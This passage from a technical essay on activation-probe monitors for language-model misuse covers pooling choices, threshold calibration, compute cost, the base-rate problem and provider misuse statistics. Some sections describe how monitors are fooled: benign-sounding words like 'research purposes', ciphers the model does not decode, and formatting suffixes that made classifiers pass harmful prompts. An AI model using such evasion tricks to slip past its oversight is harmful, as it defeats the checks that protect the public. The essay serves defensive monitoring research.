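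On short texts the ranking can reverse. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests on conversations of up to 4,000 tokens, attention-weighted, softmax and mean probes did best. They suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its words. Probes that take a maximum did nearly as well on one set of medical texts, where individual words may have been enough to show the stakes.

Other studies also disagree about taking the maximum. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that it was worse than reading the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC, but its probes were trained only on last tokens. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which looks for false statements in long answers, taking the maximum worked best in all six conditions, so no rule is best everywhere. A provider that expects short hazardous passages in very long prompts has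 good reason to use windows, and should test them on prompts as long as the ones its users send.

### Technical vocabulary and disguised text

Single words can still mislead a probe that takes the whole text into account. McKenzie and colleagues wrote a message from someone who had fetched a food delivery through emergency exit doors and wondered whether that was wrong. Their attention-weighted probe classified the message as high-stakes, but as low-stakes once they deleted "emergency". The probe also made the opposite error. In a request about a signal jammer, it scored the word "jammer" as hazardous but put most of the attention weight on "research" and "purposes", and it classified the message as low-stakes.

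Such errors matter most in biology and chemistry, where experts use the same terms as attackers. He and colleagues argue that more harmless training examples do not fully solve the problem, because under the usual training rules a few high-scoring tokens determine the outcome. Their rule trains on the average of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and adds a penalty when the scores in a harmless exchange are uneven. At a 1% false positive rate, they report a detection rate 35.55% higher, in relative terms, than that of other strong streaming probes, which score a reply as the model writes it. That improvement would raise a detection rate of 40% to about 54%.

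In chemistry the gain was smaller, between 1.7 and 2.8 points of log-space AUROC on three models, and on one of them it was about as large as the variation between training runs. The rule also requires less agreement than it seems to, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens and a single extreme token can raise the scores of all eight windows. He and colleagues acknowledge that long professional conversations full of technical terms still cause errors.

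Their cipher experiment gives firmer evidence that a probe can use what the model has decoded. When they encoded text with five ciphers that the model could not read, the probe's AUROC was about 0.60, not far above guessing. They then fine-tuned the model to understand the ciphers and applied the same probe without retraining it. Its AUROC rose to as much as 0.9885, compared with 0.999 on plain text. A probe of this kind therefore depends on the model's own understanding and would be of little use against a code that the model copies without decoding.

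### Setting the threshold

A monitor that scores a reply as the model writes it raises an alarm the first time the running score crosses the threshold. To set the threshold, a developer therefore runs the probe on harmless exchanges and records the highest running score in each. With 100,000 exchanges and a false positive limit of 0.1%, the developer sets the threshold just below the 100th-highest of these scores.

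Cunningham and colleagues calibrate their classifiers in this way to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. That limit holds for conversations like those in WildChat, but not necessarily for questions from a laboratory. At the same setting, their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate text classifier did. Gao found a similar problem with AI agents, where thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms allowed 18.7–20% on new tasks.

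### What a probe costs

Because a probe reuses the model's activations, its only cost is one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. With L layers of d numbers each, that makes 2Ld operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues base their estimate on 46 layers of 4,096 numbers:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000

A separate language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, which gives 8 billion for a model with four billion parameters.

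McKenzie and colleagues list 62 layers of 5,376 numbers each for Gemma 3 27B, which differs from the figures Cunningham and colleagues give for the same model. With McKenzie and colleagues' figures, the probe needs about 667,000 operations, and the external model needs about 12,000 times as many instead of 21,000. The difference doesn't matter in practice. Gemma 3 27B itself uses about 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds roughly 0.001% to the computation and the small external model adds 15%.

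McKenzie and colleagues' probe read a single layer of Llama 3.3 70B and used about a millionth of the computation needed by language-model monitors of similar accuracy. Their whole project, including failed experiments, cost about $7,000 in computing. A 2024 workshop paper, *Activation Monitoring*, had already reported that simple probes were competitive in accuracy with strong text classifiers.

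The saving shrinks when the model has to process extra text for the monitor. When computing power is available, Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing, which means adding a question about the passage before running the probe. The model then has to process the exchange again, and the number of times depends on where the question goes. Suppose a provider checks a 2,000-token exchange for ten kinds of content, with a 50-token question for each. If the question comes before the exchange, the model has to process the whole exchange again for each kind, about 20,500 tokens in all. If the questions come after the exchange, the model processes it once for all ten, and the total is about 2,500 tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that questions at the end helped almost as much as questions at the start.

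Combining the probe with the model's own yes-or-no answer did not substantially improve on the better of the two, and adding solved examples to the question did not help the model answer it. Anecdotally, a much smaller model trained specifically for moderation matched or slightly beat the paper's best methods. Prompted probing may therefore offer little for a category that a provider already monitors with such a model.

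### Probes on sparse-autoencoder features

A probe can also read a sparse autoencoder's features instead of raw activations. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported preliminary results from using this approach to detect prompts about bioweapons, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained one classifier on features and another on raw activations, using AI-written prompts. On prompts translated into other languages or encoded, such as in base64, the feature classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier reached 0.90. On prompts written by people, the raw-activation classifier was slightly better.

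The features proved most useful for finding a fault in the training data. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, because such instructions were more common in the harmless examples. Bricken and colleagues wrote three endings with instructions like these, one of which asked for 2,000 words with research quotes, and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both classifiers then labelled almost all of the 900 results harmless. The raw classifier had picked up the same false clue, but this was not visible in its weights. Endings based on its largest weights were mostly thank-yous, and they fooled the classifiers far less often.

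Later work has weakened the case that features make better detectors. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful prompts of unfamiliar kinds, and the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that malicious-prompt classifiers built on features also rely on accidental clues in their data sets.

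Tillman and Mossing's more favourable results depended on how they combined values across the text. Taking each feature's maximum helped a great deal, but taking each raw activation's maximum made the probe worse, probably because a high value of one feature has a fairly definite meaning and a high value of one raw activation usually doesn't. Even so, when they trained on one language or format and tested on another, the feature probes did worse than plain last-token probes in two of four cases. For now, features look more useful for auditing a probe's training data than for replacing raw activations.

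### Learning from very few real cases

Training probes on stand-ins for events that nobody has yet observed dates back at least to 2023, when a proposal for "coup probes" addressed AI systems that might try to seize control. Its author tested the idea using advice about theft as the stand-in. The training set held 43 answers that gave such advice and 1,000 ordinary ones, and the probe used activations from the middle layer of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. At a threshold that flagged 8 of 805 harmless answers, it caught all 46 unaltered test examples of theft advice. Detection fell most on French translations, perhaps because the model's French was poor. The harmless answers came from a general collection of instructions, so the experiment did not show whether the probe could distinguish theft advice from harmless text on a related subject, such as a locksmith's manual.

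McKenzie and colleagues gave the method a harder test by training probes only on requests invented by GPT-4o, then testing them on six collections that included medical notes, mental-health posts and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the alternatives could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

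These figures may overstate the probes' performance, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test examples and the team discarded ambiguous cases. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run improved its AUROC noticeably, and with more of them the probe outperformed Llama 3.3 70B prompted as a classifier.

For hazardous knowledge, a provider may not have even 16 confirmed positives, though it has plenty of harmless traffic. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this imbalance with spam emails and dishonest answers. They trained probes on one to ten positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or many more. For spam, using 1,750 negatives instead of an equal number raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 and their detection rate at 1% false positives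 by 9.3 points. For dishonesty, using 340 negatives raised these measures by 0.055 and 3.4 points. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gain almost disappeared.

The additional negatives did not always help. When the probes trained on a few spam emails were applied to text messages, their detection rate was 3.1 points lower with the large set of negatives than with the balanced one. Harmless traffic from one product may therefore be poor training data for a probe used on another.

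Doubling the number of spam training examples by adding ones written by GPT-4o-mini raised the detection rate by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling it with real ones. Using GPT-4o-mini to multiply the number of examples by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn its style. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that spam is a simple concept for a modern model and that success in detecting it does not guarantee success with subtler targets.

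Training a probe on ten real cases is also easier than measuring how well it works. If a provider tested the probe on ten others and it caught them all, the provider could be 95% confident only that the true detection rate was above 74%, assuming future attacks resembled the ten test cases.

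## The base-rate argument

A provider cannot work out how many of a probe's alarms will be correct from its detection rate alone, even if it knows that rate exactly. Computer security researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s with intrusion detection systems, programs that search a network's logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms limit such systems more than missed attacks do. A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compares the low false-alarm rate this requires with the performance of detectors at the time.

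The base-rate fallacy is interpreting a test result without considering how common the condition is. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, and so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

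### The premises

Axelsson applied the same reasoning to an imaginary site with a few dozen workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. The argument has four premises:

1. The site's computers write about a million audit records a day. An audit record is a log entry for a single action, such as opening a file.
2. Attackers attempt one or two intrusions a day. This was a guess, because real figures were hard to find.
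3. An average intrusion affects about ten records, an estimate from an earlier study of attacks on SunOS machines.
4. One security officer, who has other duties too, handles the alarms and will stop taking them seriously if about half are false.

With two intrusions a day, 20 records in a million come from intrusions, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector flags all 20 and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it also flags about 10 harmless records, so its precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) is about two-thirds. If it catches only 70% of the intrusive records, precision falls to 58%. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2% even if the detector catches every intrusive record. Axelsson concluded that a useful detector needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 or lower.

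The premise about the security officer has the weakest support. Nobody had run experiments on alarm fatigue in computer security, so Axelsson relied on studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that most operators lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false.

The officer also learns almost nothing from the absence of an alarm. At this base rate, a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of the records correctly. Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is therefore a useless measure of a monitor's quality when hazardous cases are rare.

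### Detectors of the 1990s

Axelsson compared the requirement with three sets of published results, using the most favourable figure wherever a study gave a range. Lincoln Laboratory had tested several detectors on a simulated network for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Warrender and colleagues had tested detection methods on records, mostly from computers in real use, of the requests that programs make to the operating system. Helman and Liepins had studied two anomaly detectors, which flag unusual activity instead of looking for known attacks.

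Both anomaly detectors and two of the three DARPA entries in the comparison had false positive rates at least ten times too high. The best DARPA entry came close to the requirement, as did two of the methods that Warrender and colleagues tested. Several systems missed the requirement by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and at the imaginary site between one in ten and one in 1,000 of their alarms would have been correct.

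Even the good results were uncertain. In the DARPA test, detection rates fell sharply on attacks the developers had not seen before. False positive rates did not rise, but Axelsson suspected this was only because harmless background traffic had not changed between training and testing. In the 1999 paper, he had doubted that any kind of detector could reach a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching at least half of all attacks. In the 2000 paper, he left the question open and added that proving that no detector could meet this standard would take as much work as showing that one could.

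### Bayes's rule and the tolerable false positive rate

The calculation works for any monitor. Let π be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Hazardous exchanges that the monitor flags make up a share πd of all traffic, and harmless exchanges that it flags make up a share (1 − π)f. Precision, P, is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

P = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

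This is Bayes's rule applied to alarms, and Axelsson calls P the Bayesian detection rate.

Suppose a provider handles 100 million exchanges a day and 100 of them are hazardous, so that π is one in a million. The table shows what different false positive rates would mean for this provider.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision at 90% detection | Precision at 100% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
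| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| 9 in 10 million | 90 | 50% | 52.6% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 90% | 90.9% |

A provider that wants a given precision can solve Bayes's rule for the largest false positive rate it can tolerate:

f ≤ d · π / (1 − π) · (1 − P) / P

With a detection rate of 90% and a precision of 50%, the limit is 0.0000009, or 9 in 10 million. Counting gives the same answer. The monitor raises 90 correct alarms a day, so it may raise at most 90 false ones across the 99,999,900 harmless exchanges. Axelsson's requirement of 1 in 100,000, already demanding in 1999, would be about 11 times too lax here.

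The last two columns of the table differ very little. Writing Bayes's rule in terms of odds shows why:

P / (1 − P) = π / (1 − π) · d / f

An alarm multiplies the odds that an exchange is hazardous by d/f. In the example the odds start at 1 to 999,999, so an alarm has to multiply them by about a million to make them even. Raising the detection rate d from 90% to its maximum of 100% improves the ratio by only a ninth, whereas lowering the false positive rate f can raise it without limit. Halving f from 9 to 4.5 in 10 million raises precision from 50% to 67%. Perfect detection would raise precision only to 52.6%, but it would still be worth having because it would catch ten more hazardous exchanges a day.

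A provider might even benefit from a lower detection rate. If a higher threshold cut the detection rate from 90% to 45% and the false positive rate by a factor of ten, the monitor would raise 45 correct alarms and 9 false ones a day, for a precision of 83%. It would also miss 55 hazardous exchanges a day instead of 10.

Current detectors can fall far short of the ratio that the example requires. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports tests of detectors that look for signs that planted instructions have taken over an AI agent. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, with a threshold set to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one, which implies that d/f was about 4. With one hazardous case in a million,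 the same d/f would give roughly 250,000 false alarms for every correct one. A stricter threshold would probably raise d/f, but it is very unlikely to raise it by a factor of 250,000, which is the increase needed for half the alarms to be correct.

### A bound from the flag rate

The bottom line of Bayes's rule, πd + (1 − π)f, is the flag rate, F. Precision is therefore πd/F, and because d cannot exceed 1,

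P ≤ π / F

Precision cannot exceed the base rate divided by the flag rate. At the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for Claude, the provider in the example would flag 50,000 exchanges a day. At most 100 of them could be hazardous, so precision could not exceed 0.2%, however good the probe. To reach 50%, the provider could flag at most 200 exchanges a day.

The 0.2% limit applies to the example's base rate, which may be far from the real one for Claude. If one exchange in 10,000 were hazardous, the limit would be 20%. The inequality also gives a minimum for the base rate, because π must be at least P × F. If a provider flagged 0.05% of exchanges and its reviewers judged a tenth of those to be truly hazardous, the base rate would have to be at least 5 in 100,000, or 50 times the rate in the example.

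*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that the flag rate and the false positive rate are almost equal when hazardous exchanges are this rare. In the example, a flag rate of 0.05% implies a false positive rate of at least 0.0499%.

The same paper describes a limit on monitors that give only a few possible scores, such as whole numbers from 1 to 10. If one harmless exchange in 10,000 gets a 10, no threshold can bring the false positive rate below 1 in 10,000 without switching the monitor off. In the example that would mean at least 10,000 false alarms a day. Language models that rate exchanges on a short scale have this problem. A probe gives a continuous score, so it can at least rank the most suspicious exchanges against one another.

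### The unit and the base rate

A false positive rate can't be interpreted without knowing what it is a percentage of. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) cite a detector with published false-alarm rates of 4% and 14% and point out that it was unclear whether these were percentages of packets, sessions or something else.

Axelsson acknowledged the problem and handled it by treating ten audit records as one "event", so that each intrusion took up exactly one event. Suppose instead that the detector at the imaginary site judged single records, with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per record. It would flag 20 intrusive records and 10 harmless ones, for a precision of 67%. But the 20 correct alarms would concern only two intrusions, while the 10 false alarms could concern ten unrelated matters. An officer investigating incidents would then find that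 2 of 12 were real, or 17%. If the detector judged whole events with the same false positive rate per event, there would be two real incidents and one false one.

The exchange is a natural unit for language models because the monitor can stop a reply as the model writes it. But it is a poor unit for a provider that wants to find attackers, since a single attacker may send hundreds of messages.

The base rate is also not constant. Gates and Taylor list "attacks are rare" among nine assumptions that anomaly detection researchers had adopted with little testing. Axelsson expected attacks to make up a shrinking share of all records, because faster computers would produce more records and attacks would not increase as quickly. Similarly, a language model's base rate would fall if harmless use grew faster than harmful use.

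Whether a monitor is judged informative can depend on the assumed base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict a model's unethical actions, assumes that 8% of cases are bad. This figure is an estimate for malicious user queries, used as the closest available stand-in. The benchmark counts a monitor as informative if it misses no more than 25% of the bad cases and has a precision of at least 70%. At a base rate of 8%, a monitor that catches 75% of the bad cases meets this standard if its false positive rate is at most about 2.8%. At a base rate of one in a million, its false positive rate could be no higher than about 3 in 10 million.

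A provider can raise the base rate by screening only the traffic where attacks are more likely. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests this for defences against deception, for instance by checking callers only when they ask for a large transfer. By the paper's calculation, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts one in 1,000 harmless interactions has a precision of 47.4% if attacks make up 0.1% of interactions. In the table above, where one interaction in a million is an attack, the same defence has a precision of 0.09%.

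Suppose the provider in the example first applies a topic filter that passes only 1% of exchanges to the monitor, including 95 of the 100 hazardous ones. The base rate among the remaining million exchanges is almost 100 times higher, and the monitor can now reach 50% precision with a false positive rate of about 1 in 12,000. Much of this gain may be illusory, because the filter mostly removes exchanges about things like recipes and holiday plans, which the monitor would rarely have flagged anyway. The harmless questions from virologists and chemists remain. These are the hardest to tell from hazardous ones, and the monitor's false positive rate on them may be far above its average.

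False-alarm rates can differ greatly between kinds of harmless traffic. Sharma and colleagues found that their text classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers generally did better, so some of these errors came from the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, changing the proportion of hard negatives among the harmless sessions moved precision from 3.9% to 11.7%, with the same detector, threshold and attack rate.

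### Errors that coincide

Bayes's rule uses only average rates, so a monitor's errors need not be independent of one another. Independence matters when a provider combines several monitors or tries to establish a very low false positive rate by testing.

A provider could run two monitors and act only when both flag an exchange. Suppose each catches 95% of hazardous exchanges and flags one harmless exchange in 1,000. If their errors were independent, together they would catch about 90% of hazardous exchanges and flag one harmless exchange in a million. In the example, this gives 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones a day, a precision of 47%, so two ordinary monitors would almost meet the target. But if 5% of the harmless exchanges flagged by the first monitor also triggered the second, the pair would raise 5,000 false alarms a day and precision would drop to 1.8%. Whether layers of defence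 multiply each other's strength therefore depends almost entirely on how much their false alarms overlap. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and text classifiers tend to err on different exchanges. This is encouraging, but they measured it on attempted jailbreaks, whereas precision depends on overlap among harmless exchanges.

A monitor's misses can also coincide with the model's own failures to refuse, though ideally the two would be unrelated. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that, at a false positive rate of 1%, each monitor's catch rate was 1.1 to 6.4 times as high for requests the model refused as for requests it answered. Of 344 requests that the model answered only when the wording was indirect, the best monitor caught 56% and the worst caught 7%.

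A detection rate measured on a general collection of harmful prompts may therefore greatly overstate the share of hazardous exchanges that a monitor would catch. A lower detection rate also reduces precision. A monitor that caught only 7% of the hazardous exchanges in the example would need a false positive rate of 7 in 100 million to reach 50% precision.

Showing that a monitor's false-alarm rate is this low requires a very large test. By Gao's formula, a provider would need about 3.3 million harmless test exchanges with no false alarms to be 95% sure that the rate was no higher than 9 in 10 million. Gao adds that the examples must be independent and come from the same kind of traffic as the monitor will face. A thousand prompts from one chemistry course would be much weaker evidence than a thousand from unrelated users.

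A provider with 100 million exchanges a day has plenty of traffic to sample, but it would not know that the sample was harmless. At a base rate of one in a million, 3.3 million random exchanges would include about three hazardous ones. A good probe would give those three some of the highest scores, in the range where the provider wants to set the threshold. Someone would have to read the top-scoring exchanges and remove the hazardous ones before setting it.

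### Whether an alarm has to be precise

Axelsson based the demand for 50% precision on how many false alarms one security officer would tolerate. He also mentions an old rule among security experts that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

A probe that passed 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, as Cunningham and colleagues' does, would pass on 5.5 million exchanges a day in the example. At most 100 of them could be hazardous, so precision could not exceed 0.002%. A human reviewer could not handle that many false alarms, but a second classifier can. Such a probe therefore works well as the first step of a cascade, where a mistake uses only a little extra computation. If a monitor refuses requests or closes accounts, its mistakes harm users, and the precision it needs depends on how much harm each of those actions does.

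An imprecise alarm can also be useful as evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers defenders for whom acting on every alarm is too costly because attackers are rare, but ignoring alarms would make the detector pointless. It derives how long they should wait for further signals before acting. In simulations, a simplified version of this waiting rule did better than common alternatives such as acting after a fixed number of alarms.

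The odds form of Bayes's rule shows why waiting for more than one alarm can help. Suppose one user in a million is an attacker, and an alarm is 900 times as likely for an attacker as for anyone else. After one alarm, the chance that the user is an attacker is about 1 in 1,100. After a second alarm that is independent of the first, it is 45%. But a harmless specialist who triggers one false alarm is likely to trigger another for the same reason, so in practice repeated alarms would raise the probability more slowly than this.

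The base-rate argument implies that a provider cannot treat a single alarm as proof of misuse unless the false positive rate is extremely low, but imprecise monitors may still be useful.

### Why research detectors were seldom deployed

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine-learning detectors for network intrusions did well in research but hardly anyone ran them on real networks. They wrote mainly about anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag the rest. They argued that machine learning is much better at recognising things similar to what it has already seen than at finding something new. Spam filters work because they learn from examples of both spam and ordinary mail.

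This objection applies less to activation monitors, because developers train probes on both hazardous and harmless examples. It still applies in part, because language models wrote most of the hazardous examples and a real attacker may behave differently.

Sommer and Paxson also named five practical difficulties. Of these, the serious consequences of errors carry over most directly to language models. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but a false intrusion alarm takes an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can compromise a whole network. With a language model, a false alarm can interrupt legitimate work and a missed detection can help someone cause mass harm.

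Normal traffic varies greatly for language models, as it does on computer networks. Networks change so much from hour to hour and site to site that a detector has no stable baseline for normal activity. Similarly, several probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts failed on very long ones.

A third difficulty was what Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. An analyst who learns that some traffic is unusual still does not know whether it is an attack. This is less of a problem when monitoring language models, because a reviewer can usually read the flagged exchange and see what the user asked for. But the reviewer often cannot tell whether the user is a researcher or an attacker. Whether an activity counts as malicious also depends on the site's policy. Gates and Taylor give the example of file-sharing between users' computers, which a military site might treat as malicious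 and a university as normal.

Intrusion-detection researchers had few public records of real traffic, and they often used the simulated Lincoln Laboratory data and assumed it was representative. A language model provider can now test its monitor on its own traffic, although it still has few confirmed attacks. Academic researchers usually have neither real traffic nor confirmed attacks to test on.

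The fifth difficulty, sound evaluation, remains largely unsolved. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. In test sets that mixed good and bad cases, between 16% and 86% of the cases were bad, and none of the evaluations varied that share to test how detectors would perform when attacks were rare. They then trained their own detectors on one collection of agent sessions and tested them on another. None did better than chance, including a design that reached an AUROC of 0.996 when trained and tested on the second collection. A language model prompted to audit the agent's actions, which had not been trained on either collection, reached an AUROC of 0.930 on the second. If 2% of sessions were attacks, about nine in ten of its alarms would still be false.

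## How rare hazardous use is

The base rate of one hazardous exchange in a million is an assumption. Evidence about the real rate comes mostly from providers' reports of misuse they have caught, and these reports count different things, such as research projects, users, accounts or networks of accounts.

### What providers have found in biology

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five biological cases:

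- A platform serving dozens of life scientists sent Claude a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request.
- A researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because classifiers guarded the stronger models, all of this took place on Claude's weakest ones.
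- An account that resold access to more than a dozen customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer drafted a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour.
- A researcher built a catalogue of venom toxins and a program for optimising them, with new painkillers among the stated aims.
- Another researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme.

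Anthropic's five cases were the most notable and novel it had found, and the company warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so their number does not indicate how often such misuse happens. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though Anthropic had reason to suspect this group, and some had notable dual-use potential. Because the search covered a selected group and counted projects, it does not show what share of all exchanges is hazardous.

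OpenAI has more known cases. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into people who asked ChatGPT how to make these weapons and poisons in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. If we assume round figures of 500 such people and 500 million users, they made up one user in a million.

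The base rate may also change with each new model, so a measurement from one model may be out of date when the next is released. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) links a surge in such questions to an upgrade of ChatGPT that summer.

### When an investigation leaves the answer open

Anthropic investigated all five biological cases and banned the accounts, but it does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Their work could have served medicine or weapons, and interviewing them might not settle which, even if they answered honestly. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

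This matters because measuring precision requires knowing which alarms were correct. Suppose reviewers examine 100 alarms, judge 20 hazardous and 50 harmless, and cannot decide about the other 30. Precision is then between 20% and 50%. Reviewing 10,000 alarms would fix those two limits more exactly but would not bring them closer together. If "hazardous" means that the user had malicious intent, anywhere from none to all of Anthropic's five cases could be hazardous.

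Judging exchanges by their content leaves less doubt, but people still have to agree on which content counts as hazardous. The classifier on the models in these cases had a narrower target than the one on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic designed it mainly to stop novices from re-creating known weapons, and it let through most of the work in the last three cases. That was correct under the narrow definition, but the classifier missed three of the five cases if hazardous use includes all dual-use research with dangerous potential.

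The ChatGPT cases are similarly hard to label. According to Pearl, experts judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", but the accuracy of an answer doesn't show whether the user meant harm. OpenAI says it notifies the authorities when it considers a threat credible, and it banned these users without doing so. According to CybersecAsia, nobody knows whether similar requests to other companies' chatbots came from malicious users or from people testing the systems.

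Tests could easily outnumber real attacks. When Cunningham and colleagues tried out their final system, testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past its safeguards. At the running example's 100 hazardous exchanges a day, real users would take more than five years to produce that many. If such tests ran on a public service, a provider could correctly classify their content as hazardous but mistake the testers for attackers.

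Some other kinds of misuse are much easier to confirm. Anthropic (2026) filed 15,079 child-safety reports in the first half of the year, and 12,614 of them came from matching uploads against the digital fingerprints of known abuse material. Reviewers have no comparable reference to match a virologist's question against.

### Cyber misuse and the limits of counting bans

In cybersecurity, the user's conduct is often better evidence of intent. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 Claude accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 were used to develop malware and 54 to move around inside a network the user had broken into.

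The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, because the study needed enough detail to classify each attacker's techniques. The count also excludes any attackers Anthropic didn't catch. Assuming 50 million accounts used Claude that year, the 832 are about one in 60,000.

An average like this can hide large differences between products. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the attackers had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If a fifth of all accounts used Claude Code, the base rate among those accounts would be four times the overall average and 16 times the rate among all other accounts.

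Trends are just as hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of attackers as medium risk or higher in the first half of the study and 56% in the second. They accept that better detection may explain part of the increase.

Total bans are an even worse guide. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of that year. In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million, more than 16 times as many. Hazardous use may not have grown nearly as fast, because the later total covers all kinds of violations, including breaches of the rules on where people may use Claude. It also includes mistaken bans. Users appealed 398,000 bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000. The total also omits hazardous accounts that nobody noticed.

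OpenAI counts networks instead of accounts. It had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). This figure can't be converted into a number of accounts at a fixed rate, because the number of accounts per network varies. Anthropic traced a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to one company's effort to copy Claude's abilities, while the single account in the poxvirus case served more than a dozen people. OpenAI's 2026 report, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, adds that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages, so each provider may see only part of an operation.

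Developers' test sets cannot show how rare hazardous use is either, because developers choose what goes into them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, for instance, reports error rates on deliberately difficult conversations and cautions that they do not represent average traffic.

### Correcting the flag rate

A flag rate at least has a known denominator. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they screen a population with an imperfect test and want to know how many people really have a disease. Their standard correction carries the names of Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978. It follows from the equation for the flag rate, F = πd + (1 − π)f, solved for the base rate:

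π = (F − f) / (d − f)

The symbols mean the same as in Bayes's rule. Epidemiologists call the base rate (π) the "true prevalence" and the flag rate (F) the "apparent prevalence".

The correction works well for common conditions. If a test detects 90% of cases with a 5% false positive rate, and 20% of people test positive, the true prevalence is 17.6%. If the false positive rate is really 4%, the estimate rises only to 18.6%.

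It fails for rare events. The next table uses an assumed detection rate of 90% and the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on Claude.

| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.051% | Below zero, which is impossible |
| 0.0499% | 1 in 900,000 |
| 0.049% | 1 in 90,000 |
| 0.045% | 1 in 18,000 |
| 0.025% | 1 in 3,600 |
| 0% | 1 in 1,800 |

Lowering the false positive rate from 0.0499% to 0.049%, a change of less than a thousandth of a percentage point, multiplies the estimate by ten. An error in the detection rate affects the estimate much less. Halving that rate from 90% to 45% only doubles the estimate.

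No realistic test could measure the false positive rate closely enough to estimate a base rate of one in a million. In a test on 100,000 harmless exchanges, a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.05% would flag about 50, give or take 14 by chance. That margin alone makes the estimated base rate uncertain by about 150 in a million either way. Estimating a base rate of one in a million to within about half its value would take about 7.7 billion exchanges that the provider knew to be harmless.

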